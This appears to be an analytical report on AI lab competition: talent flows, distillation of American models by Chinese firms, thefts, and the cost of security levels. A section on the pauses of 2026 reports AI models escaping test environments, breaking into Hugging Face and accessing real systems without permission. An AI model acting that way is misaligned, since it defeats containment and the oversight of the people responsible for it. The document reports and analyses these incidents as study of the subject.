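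China's government restricts foreign travel by some AI researchers. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reports, from unnamed sources, that people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need official approval to travel abroad. The controls began at DeepSeek, and other employers have since asked top researchers to hand over their passports, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. Nobody outside the system seems to know exactly whom the rules cover. In a better-documented case, described in Nusca's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026), the government told Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company founded in China, and barred the founders from leaving the country. Rules in force since July 2026 also limit sending technical staff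 abroad in connection with banned exports, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.

China has a plausible reason to fear losing researchers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for living costs, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay in the United States. But researchers who can't travel also miss conferences and conversations with foreign colleagues, and Chinese labs still have more to learn from American labs than American labs do from them. Scientists who were cut off from the best foreign work by the First World War became less productive. The travel restrictions on AI researchers are much milder, since papers and open models still cross borders freely, but they may make some people reluctant to work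 for a leading Chinese lab.

### What the old employer loses

When a researcher leaves, the old lab keeps the code and documents but loses someone who knows why the code is written the way it is. Axios says departures can also interrupt projects and unsettle the remaining staff. No available figures measure how many months a departure delays a lab's work.

The cost of preventing departures is easier to see. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that OpenAI has given new staff their shares sooner and paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million. OpenAI also reportedly offered some staff bonuses of more than $2 million and at least $20 million in extra equity to stop them joining a start-up founded by its former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Companies that spend tens of billions of dollars on computing can afford even these bonuses. OODA Loop's *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent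 war* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's offers, saying it would be unfair to equally good colleagues whom Meta hadn't approached.

DeepMind seems the most likely to have lost time. Language and multimodal specialists (people who work on models that handle text, images and other data together) made up 19.2% of the people who recently left but only 15.6% of its recruits. The AlphaFold 2 paper named 29 authors, and 13 of them have left. But DeepMind had moved most of the 29 to other projects, so it had already decided to do less of that work. Google had also taken computing power away from one of Shazeer's projects shortly before he announced his move. In such cases, the old lab's change of priorities may have set the project back more than the departure did.

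Secrecy may also have driven some people out of DeepMind. In 2025 the lab introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers and a stricter internal review. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, notes that DeepMind's hiring figures worsened at about the same time. If the embargo contributed, it helped send competitors people who knew the methods it was meant to protect. That would fit Bostrom's point that able researchers prefer employers who let them publish. But DeepMind staff also told Nolan about large cash offers, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public, so the embargo was at most one reason among several.

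### Knowledge flows both ways

Epoch AI doubts that job changes help followers, even though the leader has more to give away. Researchers leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral, but others go the opposite way, and labs with more computing power can usually pay more. Some people also return to OpenAI. Lilian Weng left to co-found Thinking Machines, a start-up that hired about 20 of its early staff from OpenAI. In the summer of 2026 she was reportedly returning to OpenAI, where she could use what she had learned since leaving.

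A hypothetical example shows how uneven the flow of secrets has to be to protect a lead. Suppose the leader has six secret techniques that its rival lacks, the rival has two that the leader lacks, and each is worth three months, so the rival is 12 months behind. If people move in both directions until each lab has learned half of the other's secrets, the leader has seven techniques and the rival five, and the lag falls to six months. The lag would stay at 12 months if the leader learned both of the rival's techniques while the rival learned only two of the leader's six. Exchanging equal shares of their secrets therefore helps the follower catch up, and it speeds up the whole field because both labs know more.

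In practice, some labs have gained far more researchers than they lost. Anthropic, whose model led the index in September 2026, hired 22 researchers and engineers in 2025 for each one it lost, and it was the most common destination for people leaving DeepMind. Many of its recruits came from outside the leading labs, so the ratio overstates how much it learned from rivals, but very few people left who could take its own secrets elsewhere. Meta's hiring shows that a follower can draw researchers away from the leading labs for a while if it pays enough, but few followers could afford to.

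A follower that learned everything the leader knows would still need the chips. Epoch AI doubts that copying in any form, including through hiring, could make up for having a tenth of the leader's computing power. It adds that even with a perfect understanding of a rival's new model on the day of its release, a lab might need about three months to train its own version, while the leader kept improving.

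## Distillation and theft from AI companies

A company that cannot hire a leading AI developer's researchers can still learn from its products. In distillation, a developer collects answers from another company's model and trains its own model on them. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of collecting about 200 million answers from its models. Distillation probably brings those developers several months closer to the leaders, although the best estimates are educated guesses. Thieves have also taken secrets and data from American AI companies and one of their suppliers, but nobody has shown that any of these thefts sped up a rival.

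### What a model's answers can teach

Google researchers developed distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition. In its original form, a small "student" model learned from the probabilities that a large "teacher" model assigned to all the possible answers. Most people now use the word more loosely, to mean training one model on another's finished answers, which any customer can see. A developer that wants its model to learn a particular skill, such as programming, can ask the teacher mainly about that skill.

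AI companies routinely distil their own models. Google, for example, distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger ones. Academics also use distillation in their research. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing models, so a competitor that does so usually breaks a contract. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times, notes that distillation itself is legal.

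A customer who collects a model's answers never sees its weights, the code that trained it or the experiments that failed. Toner told the Senate that distillation therefore cannot steal a whole model, but can help a developer speed up or skip parts of its own training. The developer still needs a good model to start from, and chips to train it on. To build a reasoning model, the developer also needs to run reinforcement learning on practice problems, because copying another model's answers cannot fully replace it.

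But a strong model can help with the practice too. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the American security think tank CNAS, describes developers using one model to grade another's attempts. A simple program can check a sum, but it takes a capable model to judge whether a large piece of software still works after someone has rewritten it in another programming language. Developers can also use a strong model to invent practice problems and remove errors from their training data. All of this work runs on the American company's chips, so it is especially attractive to a developer that has few of its own.

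### The campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get its Claude models to answer more than 16 million requests. The companies mostly targeted Claude's abilities in reasoning, programming and using software tools, which Anthropic considers its most distinctive strengths. DeepSeek, one of the three, also had Claude grade answers.

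A second report in September named seven companies. The table combines Anthropic's February figures with those in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), an article on the September report.

| Developer | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
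| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu AI | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, June and July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Accused again |

These figures depend heavily on what Anthropic detected. In June it had told two senators that Alibaba was responsible for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware. Either the campaign grew very quickly over the summer or Anthropic found traffic it had missed. Some of the exchanges may also have had little to do with training. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly passed about 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and showed them Claude's answers. That would have improved Moonshot's service immediately, whether or not it kept the answers for training.

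Anthropic competes with these companies and has long supported export controls on chips, so it has an interest in showing that Chinese progress depends on American models. But other American companies have made similar accusations. OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from OpenAI's models, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning, though it did not say who was behind it.

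Chinese researchers have also written openly about using American models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for its investigation. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described turning about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Papers like this show that the practice is common, though they don't prove that anyone ran a secret campaign.

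The three companies accused in February did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Babu's *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*. In July, Moonshot denied that its Kimi K3 model's performance came from distillation and credited changes to the model's design. When American agencies repeated the accusations in September, the Chinese embassy in Washington called them a deliberate attack on China's progress in AI, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. Chinese officials had been less dismissive in private talks that July, when they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft, but promised nothing specific.

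Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When a new version of Claude came out, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new version within 24 hours. This suggests that answers from an older model lose much of their value once a better model is available. East Germany's spies similarly had to keep delivering new material, because the gains from each batch of documents faded.

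### How much computing it saves

The best public evidence on the size of the gain comes from DeepSeek, which distilled its own reasoning model R1 into smaller Qwen models and published the results. Epoch AI compares the models' scores on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Model size here means the number of weights a model uses at a time.

| Model | Size (billions) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
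|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Distillation improved the Qwen models' performance on GPQA as much as using several times more compute in their original training would have. On MATH, the same improvement would have required at least a hundred times more compute. Epoch is suspicious of such a large difference between the two tests because it suggests that the result depends mainly on the choice of test.

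Evidence from a wider range of tests is weaker. Olmo 3, an open model from the American Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as much text. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it could have contributed at most a factor of six. OpenAI's smaller "mini" models are probably distilled from its large ones. People comparing answers preferred the full GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, although the smaller model does noticeably worse on some tests, particularly those requiring a lot of factual knowledge. From all this, Epoch guesses that distillation can reduce the computing needed for broad ability several-fold.

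The accused companies had enough data to make this kind of saving. Distilling R1 took about 4 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute, suggests that an exchange with Claude contains around 10,000 tokens. At that rate, MiniMax would have collected more than 100 billion tokens, and even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to 1.5 billion.

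Epoch's evidence may overstate what a competitor gains from distillation. DeepSeek could use R1's full chain of thought, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic try to hide their models' reasoning. Some of the accused companies found ways to extract Claude's reasoning, but they had to get around Anthropic's efforts to stop them.

The formula in the section on reasoning models roughly converts the saving into time. If the effective compute of the leading models grows 15-fold a year, a threefold to fivefold saving is worth about five to seven months. The think tank IFP estimates six and a half months, which corresponds to a fourfold saving at the growth rate its own figures imply. IFP's estimate is also largely a guess, so its agreement with Epoch's doesn't confirm either of them.

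At the same growth rate, a fourfold saving would cut a follower's lag behind a leader with ten times as much computing from ten months to about four, which is still a large gap. The size of the student model also limits what distillation can do. Epoch would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of skills. The MATH results show that a developer that wants only a narrow skill can save much more, so distillation probably helps more in selling a cheap programming assistant than in catching up in every skill.

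### How much of China's progress it explains

American officials have made much stronger claims. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026, quoted by CNAS, described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, mainly from China. Few experts dispute that distillation happens on this scale. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They called distillation the core of six Chinese developers' strategy and said that it significantly shortened the time these companies needed to develop a model. In their summary, they don't say how many months it saved.

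The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It lists Grok 4 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, before Grok 4 in July and GPT-5 in August. The agencies may have meant later updates to DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 came out after even the period they give. They presumably have evidence that they cannot publish, but this mistake is a reason not to rely on the details they did publish.

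CNAS argues that distillation must work, because capable companies in a competitive market would not otherwise put so much effort into it. This is a good reason to think the gain exceeds the cost, but the gain could still be fairly small, since collecting answers is cheap compared with training a leading model. CNAS also notes that China has a less developed industry for producing expert-written training data, which may make its developers more dependent on American models.

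Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers follow so closely. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee much the same, citing published Chinese research that American specialists recognise as original. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several.

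Toner and Chan have the better case on the available evidence. Chinese developers are about six months closer to the leaders than IFP would expect given their shortage of chips. Distillation, better algorithms and China's other advantages together have to account for those six months, so distillation could be the largest single factor without accounting for most of them.

Chinese models come closer to American models on tests of programming and science than on abstract puzzles. Developers may have distilled the skills that are easiest to copy, but they may also have spent their limited computing on the skills that customers want, so the scores don't show how much distillation helped. Measuring its effect would require training the same model twice, once with American models' answers and once without. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model.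 Outsiders also don't have the necessary data.

American companies ran a rough version of this experiment in 2026 by making distillation harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says Zhipu AI missed its November date for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One source blamed this partly on better safeguards against distillation. Zhipu then hoped to finish by the end of the year, a delay of a month or two. New American restrictions on renting chips abroad, in force since 19 November, could push the release into 2027.

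A delay of a month or two would be consistent with a modest benefit from distillation, but it is weak evidence. GLM-5.5 has about four times as many weights as GLM-5.4, which Zhipu released that same month, and a project that large could easily run late for other reasons. Reuters also reported that the safeguards had slowed Moonshot, according to Boursorama's French translation of the same story, *Selon certaines sources, les restrictions américaines sur les puces électroniques*. Moonshot responded by collecting data from Google's and Meta's models instead. The next few Chinese models should provide better evidence, although the chip restrictions will make it hard to tell which measure caused any slowdown.

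Relying on distillation may also weaken a developer's own research. The Shanghai researchers who trained Qwen on o1's answers warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. There is some support for this worry in East Germany, where industries that received more stolen technology later applied for fewer patents. But DeepSeek and Moonshot continued to publish new methods during the alleged campaigns.

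Little evidence suggests that distillation has slowed the leading American AI companies by discouraging investment. According to Just Security, distillation undermines their business because they have to earn back the cost of training by selling access to their models. But the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend a total of $650 billion in 2026, according to Chan.

### Three thefts

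Toner's testimony also describes three cases that, unlike distillation, involved taking private information. In 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. This was potentially serious, because an important algorithmic secret can fit in a short message. But staff also discuss many ideas that lead nowhere, and an outsider may struggle to tell which ones matter. No public evidence connects the theft to a competitor's model.

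In January 2026, an American court convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, of taking large amounts of confidential information while he worked at Google in 2022 and 2023. He was the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Much of the material concerned TPUs, Google's own AI chips. China would struggle to make such chips even with the designs, because American export controls keep it from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines. The Soviet bloc had similar trouble with circuits it copied from Texas Instruments. The verdict does not establish that anyone used the files to build a chip or a model.

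In the spring of 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies. Toner thinks much of it could probably be used to train advanced models. Of the three thefts, this one may be the most useful to a follower, since using training data doesn't require a chip factory or an understanding of the leader's methods. The data would be especially valuable to Chinese developers if CNAS is right that they have trouble getting such data at home. But nobody has publicly shown that a competitor obtained the files or trained on them. The AI companies' security could not have prevented this theft, because the data was on a supplier's computers.

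These are only the thefts that somebody noticed, and the most useful ones may have gone undetected. None of Toner's three examples involves the weights of a leading model, which would give a thief an immediate and obvious benefit. Stolen methods are much harder to trace, because a rival that adopts a better technique may have invented it, hired someone who knew it or read it in a stolen message.

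### Measures against distillation

An AI company can make distillation harder by checking who its customers are and looking for large numbers of similar requests that focus on one skill. Anthropic has done both, and is developing ways to make its models' answers less useful for training other models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic also stopped customers from editing earlier parts of some conversations, to make its models' reasoning harder to extract.

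Such measures may redirect distillation more than they prevent it. Anthropic says that Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, but gave up and turned to an older model, Opus 4.6. That still helped protect Anthropic's lead, because a follower learns less from an older model. But Moonshot's switch to Google and Meta shows that a follower can also move to another company's newest model. A company's safeguards therefore lengthen followers' lag only to the extent that its competitors also protect their best models.

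OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed in April 2026 to share information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from an American think tank, warns that antitrust law limits this cooperation. American regulators said in 2014 that companies could generally share information about cyberattacks, but made an exception for details that might affect prices, which could include data about customers' usage. Cloud companies are another difficulty. Amazon, for instance, promises customers that it will not show their requests to the model's developer, so Anthropic may see little of how people use Claude through Amazon.

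The American government had mostly issued warnings by late 2026. In its memorandum, the White House promised to help companies defend themselves and to hold foreign offenders accountable. H.R. 8283, the proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would direct the government to identify and punish those responsible. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in April. In June, Osmonbekov (2026) reported that existing export controls did not cover large-scale distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July and said the government might also put offenders on the Entity List, which bars American companies from selling to them without a licence. Zhou writes that the government had put nobody on the list for distillation by mid-October.

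Just Security argues that penalties are needed because companies that distill American models currently face no real consequences. It proposes putting these companies on the Entity List first, then imposing full financial sanctions if they continue. Listing them might not achieve much. The US government put Zhipu on the list in January 2025 for helping China's military, and by September 2026 Zhipu was almost level with Meta. Other listed Chinese companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks to get around the restrictions.

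Restricting access to the best models could work better. Epoch notes that leading companies could keep their most powerful models to themselves or sell them only to chosen customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos at first. If a leader holds a model back for six months, a follower must wait six months longer to distil it, unless another company sells one as good. But the leader also loses six months of sales, which would have helped pay for its next model.

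### The cost to ordinary customers

Toner warns that many of the methods for blocking distillation would also catch legitimate customers and make American models harder to use and sell. Distillers are rare among a company's customers. Suppose that one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and that a detection system catches 90% of distillers but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million accounts, the system would flag 900 distillers and about 10,000 legitimate customers. If the company blocked every flagged account, about 11 in 12 of the blocked accounts would be legitimate. It can reduce such errors by looking for many accounts that act together, but it would then miss some smaller campaigns.

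Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the American agencies also recommend giving suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. This makes sense against a real distiller, which might respond to a block by opening new accounts. But a customer suspected by mistake may not realize there is anything to complain about, as they would if the company blocked their account, and may decide that the model is poor and buy a competitor's.

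Researchers who test AI models are particularly likely to look suspicious because, like people distilling a model, they send thousands of similar questions about one skill. If a company secretly gave them worse answers, the scores they published for the American model would be too low, and Chinese models would appear closer behind than they are.

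## What strong security costs an AI lab

Restricting what a lab's researchers can see and do slows them down, but no one seems to have published a measurement of how much. Specialists consulted by RAND expect the slowdown to become noticeable at the third of five security levels and severe at the top two. Anthropic's decision to start training its next model at least six weeks late is the clearest case of a lab accepting a delay to prevent theft. Most of the other pauses in 2026 happened because the labs' own models had got into computer systems they were supposed to stay out of.

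### RAND's five levels

In 2024, RAND defined five security levels for model weights, each based on the strongest attacker it should stop. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the same five attackers and worked out what a company would need to protect its algorithmic insights from them. Their measures add to RAND's, so a company at level 3 for insights also does everything that level 3 requires for weights. A company can still choose different levels for the two, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights if it thinks thieves mainly want the weights.

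The budgets in the table come from Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025), which supplements AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. The last column gives RAND's judgement.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Attacker's budget | Burden on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Very small |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 | Small |
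| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Up to $1 million | Noticeable, but a company can manage alone |
| 4 | Most operations by leading intelligence services | Up to $10 million | Changes how the company works; may need government help |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion | As level 4, with years of preparation |

RAND thinks many AI companies may already meet the first two security levels, and compares the third to the security of defence contractors. Even at level 5, RAND claims only that a company could plausibly stop most of the attacks.

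From RAND's level 2 up, a company keeps its weights only on servers, not laptops. A company can't confine insights this way, so RAND relies mainly on compartmentalisation to protect them, and makes it stricter at each of these levels.

### One question between two teams

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary company. One of its teams has a training recipe that saves a lot of computing power. Dr Chen, who chooses training data on another team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data. If the company has no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read.

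At level 2, Chen asks her manager, who asks the head of the training team, who sends her a summary. The arrangement depends more on good habits than on technology. Chen has to wait for two busy people, but her work is otherwise much the same.

At level 3, each team's work has a codeword, and people sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment. Staff can't use their own devices or removable drives for research, and software monitors for unusual behaviour. The owner of the recipe's compartment has to approve Chen's request. A researcher in that compartment then writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and the monitoring system raises an alert because the two teams have never exchanged anything.

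At level 5, Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. She sends her question through administrators who aren't cleared to read technical material. Two researchers write the summary in a secure building, a security officer reviews it, and her team receives it on a removable drive that no one may handle alone. Nobody works on insights from home, and some staff may have to live on site. The company may also limit access to people with one country's security clearance, which would probably have excluded Szilard and Fermi in 1940.

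If the summary doesn't quite answer Chen's question, she has to go through the extra steps again. She also can't spot a flaw in the recipe that its inventors missed, because she never sees the recipe.

A made-up calculation shows how quickly small delays add up. Suppose a researcher runs one experiment after another, each takes three working days, and each now has to wait for approval. The share of speed lost is

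wait ÷ (experiment + wait)

Waiting a third of a day slows the researcher by 10%, and waiting a full day slows them by 25%. The actual slowdown would be smaller if researchers had other useful work to do while they waited, and larger if they gave up on good ideas because asking was too much trouble.

RAND repeatedly mentions this conflict with productivity but doesn't measure it. Its specialists generally agreed that strong security would be expensive but necessary, whether they favored it or stressed the expense. They disagreed about whether particular insights were worth the expense of protecting. Only one of the 20 participants was listed as an expert in AI research, and one as an expert in AI safety. Most of the others worked in security, so they probably knew more about what the measures would prevent than about how much they would slow research.

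### What people expect it to cost

Advocates of locking down the labs think the lost progress would be modest compared with what a thief could take. They argue, for example, that the United States would be much better off developing secret methods at 90% of full speed than having all of them stolen. They also think algorithmic secrets could soon be worth as much to China as having at least ten times the computing power. At the rates in the section on reasoning models, a tenfold advantage is a lead of about ten months against a rival that can buy more chips, and more than two years against one that can't.

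The 10% figure is an illustration, not an estimate. The comparison assumes that thieves get everything without the lockdown and nothing with it. In practice, followers have stayed months behind the leaders even though the leaders' security was weak.

A better argument for a lockdown is that some trading firms keep valuable secrets that employees could explain to a competitor in an hour, and do so without housing them on site. But many of these firms can use non-competes, which AI companies in California cannot, and nobody knows how much faster the trading firms' research would go if their staff could talk freely. Advocates also argue for starting early, because a lab that tightens its rules gradually can learn which ones work, whereas a government that panics might impose all of them at once.

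Dean gives more numbers, but they concern time and staff. He expects the move from level 3 to level 5 for weights to take about 12 months, even with a top-priority government effort. He also compares how much a thief would have to copy, about 2 terabytes for the weights but only about 1 kilobyte for the best recent insights. (He calls this a difference of around a million times, but his figures imply two billion.)

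In Dean's scenario, the leading American company cuts the number of people with broad access to its latest secrets from about 2,000 in 2026 to 200 and then 100 by the end of 2027. Dean starts by assuming that 0.5% of such people are spies, which he considers roughly consistent with the Manhattan Project. If each person has that chance independently of the others, a group of 2,000 would include ten spies on average. The chance of having at least one spy would still be 63% with 200 people and 39% with 100, even though cutting the group to 100 would remove access for 95% of the original insiders.

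Dean's discussion of security levels doesn't estimate how much these cuts would slow research. In the scenario, the slowdown may be small because AI systems do most of the research by then and the company needs fewer people. If people still do most of the research when a lab makes such cuts, the slowdown could be enormous.

Other people familiar with the labs expect strong security to slow research a great deal, but they too give reasons instead of a figure. A researcher might need a second person to inspect every command that touches the weights, and might have no internet in the office. The lab might also have to keep its newest models away from much of its research until it trusts them. That restriction would slow research more as the models get better at doing it. The same improvement in the models makes the cuts in Dean's scenario tolerable.

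Strong security may hinder safety research most, because much of that research tests how the strongest available model behaves and whether other systems can supervise it. Researchers who study a model's internal workings may also need to export large amounts of data, which could reveal something about the weights. Capabilities researchers can test many of their ideas on small models, but not all, so it isn't certain that safety research would lose more.

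Secrecy has already limited outside safety checks. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither has fully done so, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. An evaluator who can't see how a company trains a model may miss the cause of a problem, even if the company isn't trying to hide it.

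### The pauses of 2026

The labs' actions in 2026 are the closest thing to a test of what security costs, but two kinds of security should be kept separate. Protection against theft keeps outsiders from getting a lab's models and methods, while containment keeps the models from accessing computers without permission.

| Lab | What it stopped or delayed | Length | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks | Containment |
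| Anthropic, summer | Some hacking tests and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Containment |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | Containment |
| Anthropic, November to January | Start of training for its next model | At least six weeks | Protection against theft, and alignment |

OpenAI's first pause followed an incident in July, when its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September one of its research models exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments during the pause, fixed the flaws they found and barred internet access. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes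 AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

Anthropic had similar trouble. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes the company's October prospectus for its public share sale. According to the prospectus, an error during tests with a partner left the testing environment connected to the internet, and four models got into real computer systems during sessions of 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic then suspended some hacking tests and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, had reported a pause at the start of September.

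Some security measures both contain a lab's models and protect their weights from theft. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. This makes it harder for a model to escape and for a thief to copy terabytes of weights. Dean had called restricting fast connections out of data centres the main difficulty in reaching level 3 security for weights, and expected companies to have good reason to restrict them in 2026. A lab that has already cut these connections to contain its models gets some protection against theft at no extra cost.

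But containment doesn't require researchers to keep secrets from one another. The pauses over containment are therefore poor evidence of how much RAND's higher security levels would slow a lab, since most of the slowdown would come from compartmentalizing information, vetting staff and limiting people's movements.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's later delay is more relevant. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pre-training, the long first stage of training, from November to January. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted better protection for its weights and better alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) presents the delay and other steps as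 the beginnings of a framework he wants the law to require.

The two aims are hard to separate. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) emphasises safety standards, while the October prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month to guard against the theft of weights and intellectual property. If both refer to the same delay, as seems likely, preventing theft was probably a major reason for it. But the alignment work might have taken six weeks anyway, in which case the security work added no time.

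Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months, so six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. He said the delay could grow "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

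Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued during the six-week delay. Their findings can still go into the new model, so it may be better than the one Anthropic would have started in November. If all research had stopped, Anthropic would have lost about 12% of a year's progress. The delay alone presumably lost it much less, unless the company extends it.

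Fortune reports that Anthropic had also transferred about 150 product engineers to security work since April. By November the company had moved dozens of technical staff to security, alignment and related work, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pre-training and running models, and it was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. These moves may slow work on new capabilities more than the delay does, because the staff can't do that work while they are in their new roles. Estimating the slowdown in months would require knowing how many researchers remained and how good they were. Many of those who moved also work on alignment and monitoring, so only part of the slowdown is due to security against theft.

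The company now trains and runs its most sensitive models on highly restricted clusters, and plans to move more of its research into similar environments. These measures are closer to RAND's higher security levels than anything else in the public record. They could cause a lasting slowdown, unlike the one-time loss of six weeks.

AI is also making some security work cheaper. Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, and it is using Claude to write replacements for software it got from other companies. This work would have taken far more engineers a few years ago. New software has risks, though, because fewer people have used it and found its faults.

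Some people doubt that the delay was a sacrifice. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see when training begins. Its writer still believes that Anthropic moved something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The legal risk is a good reason to accept that a delay happened, but it doesn't show how much progress Anthropic lost. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", although companies have an incentive to list every possible risk there.

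### Whether anything slowed down

Anthropic's customers would have noticed little change during the autumn. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the month it had planned to start pre-training the next model. The three released models came from earlier training, so their release dates don't show the effect of the delay. That effect will be visible only when the next generation appears in 2027.

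*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models by the end of November. Tech Trenches describes a narrower pause, covering some newer models until the company gets better at detecting misuse. Either way, the pause wasn't meant to prevent theft, and holding back a finished model doesn't stop the company's own researchers from using it.

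Anthropic is testing a separate rule that does limit its researchers. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art, they can't use the model for research to make later models more capable, though they can use it for safety and security work. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days after large advances. The aim is to keep AI systems from improving themselves too quickly for people to follow, so this delay shouldn't be attributed to protecting secrets either.

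There is no sign that the field as a whole slowed in 2026. In September, after the first pauses, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer. Amodei was arguing for a slower pace, so he had a reason to stress the speed, but he also knew about models the public hadn't seen.

Progress might have been faster without the pauses, but a delay of this size would be hard to detect. The leading models have recently gained 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points, and the timing of a release can shift a company's score by that much. A lasting 25% slowdown could therefore show up in public test scores within about a year, but a slowdown of a few percent probably would not.

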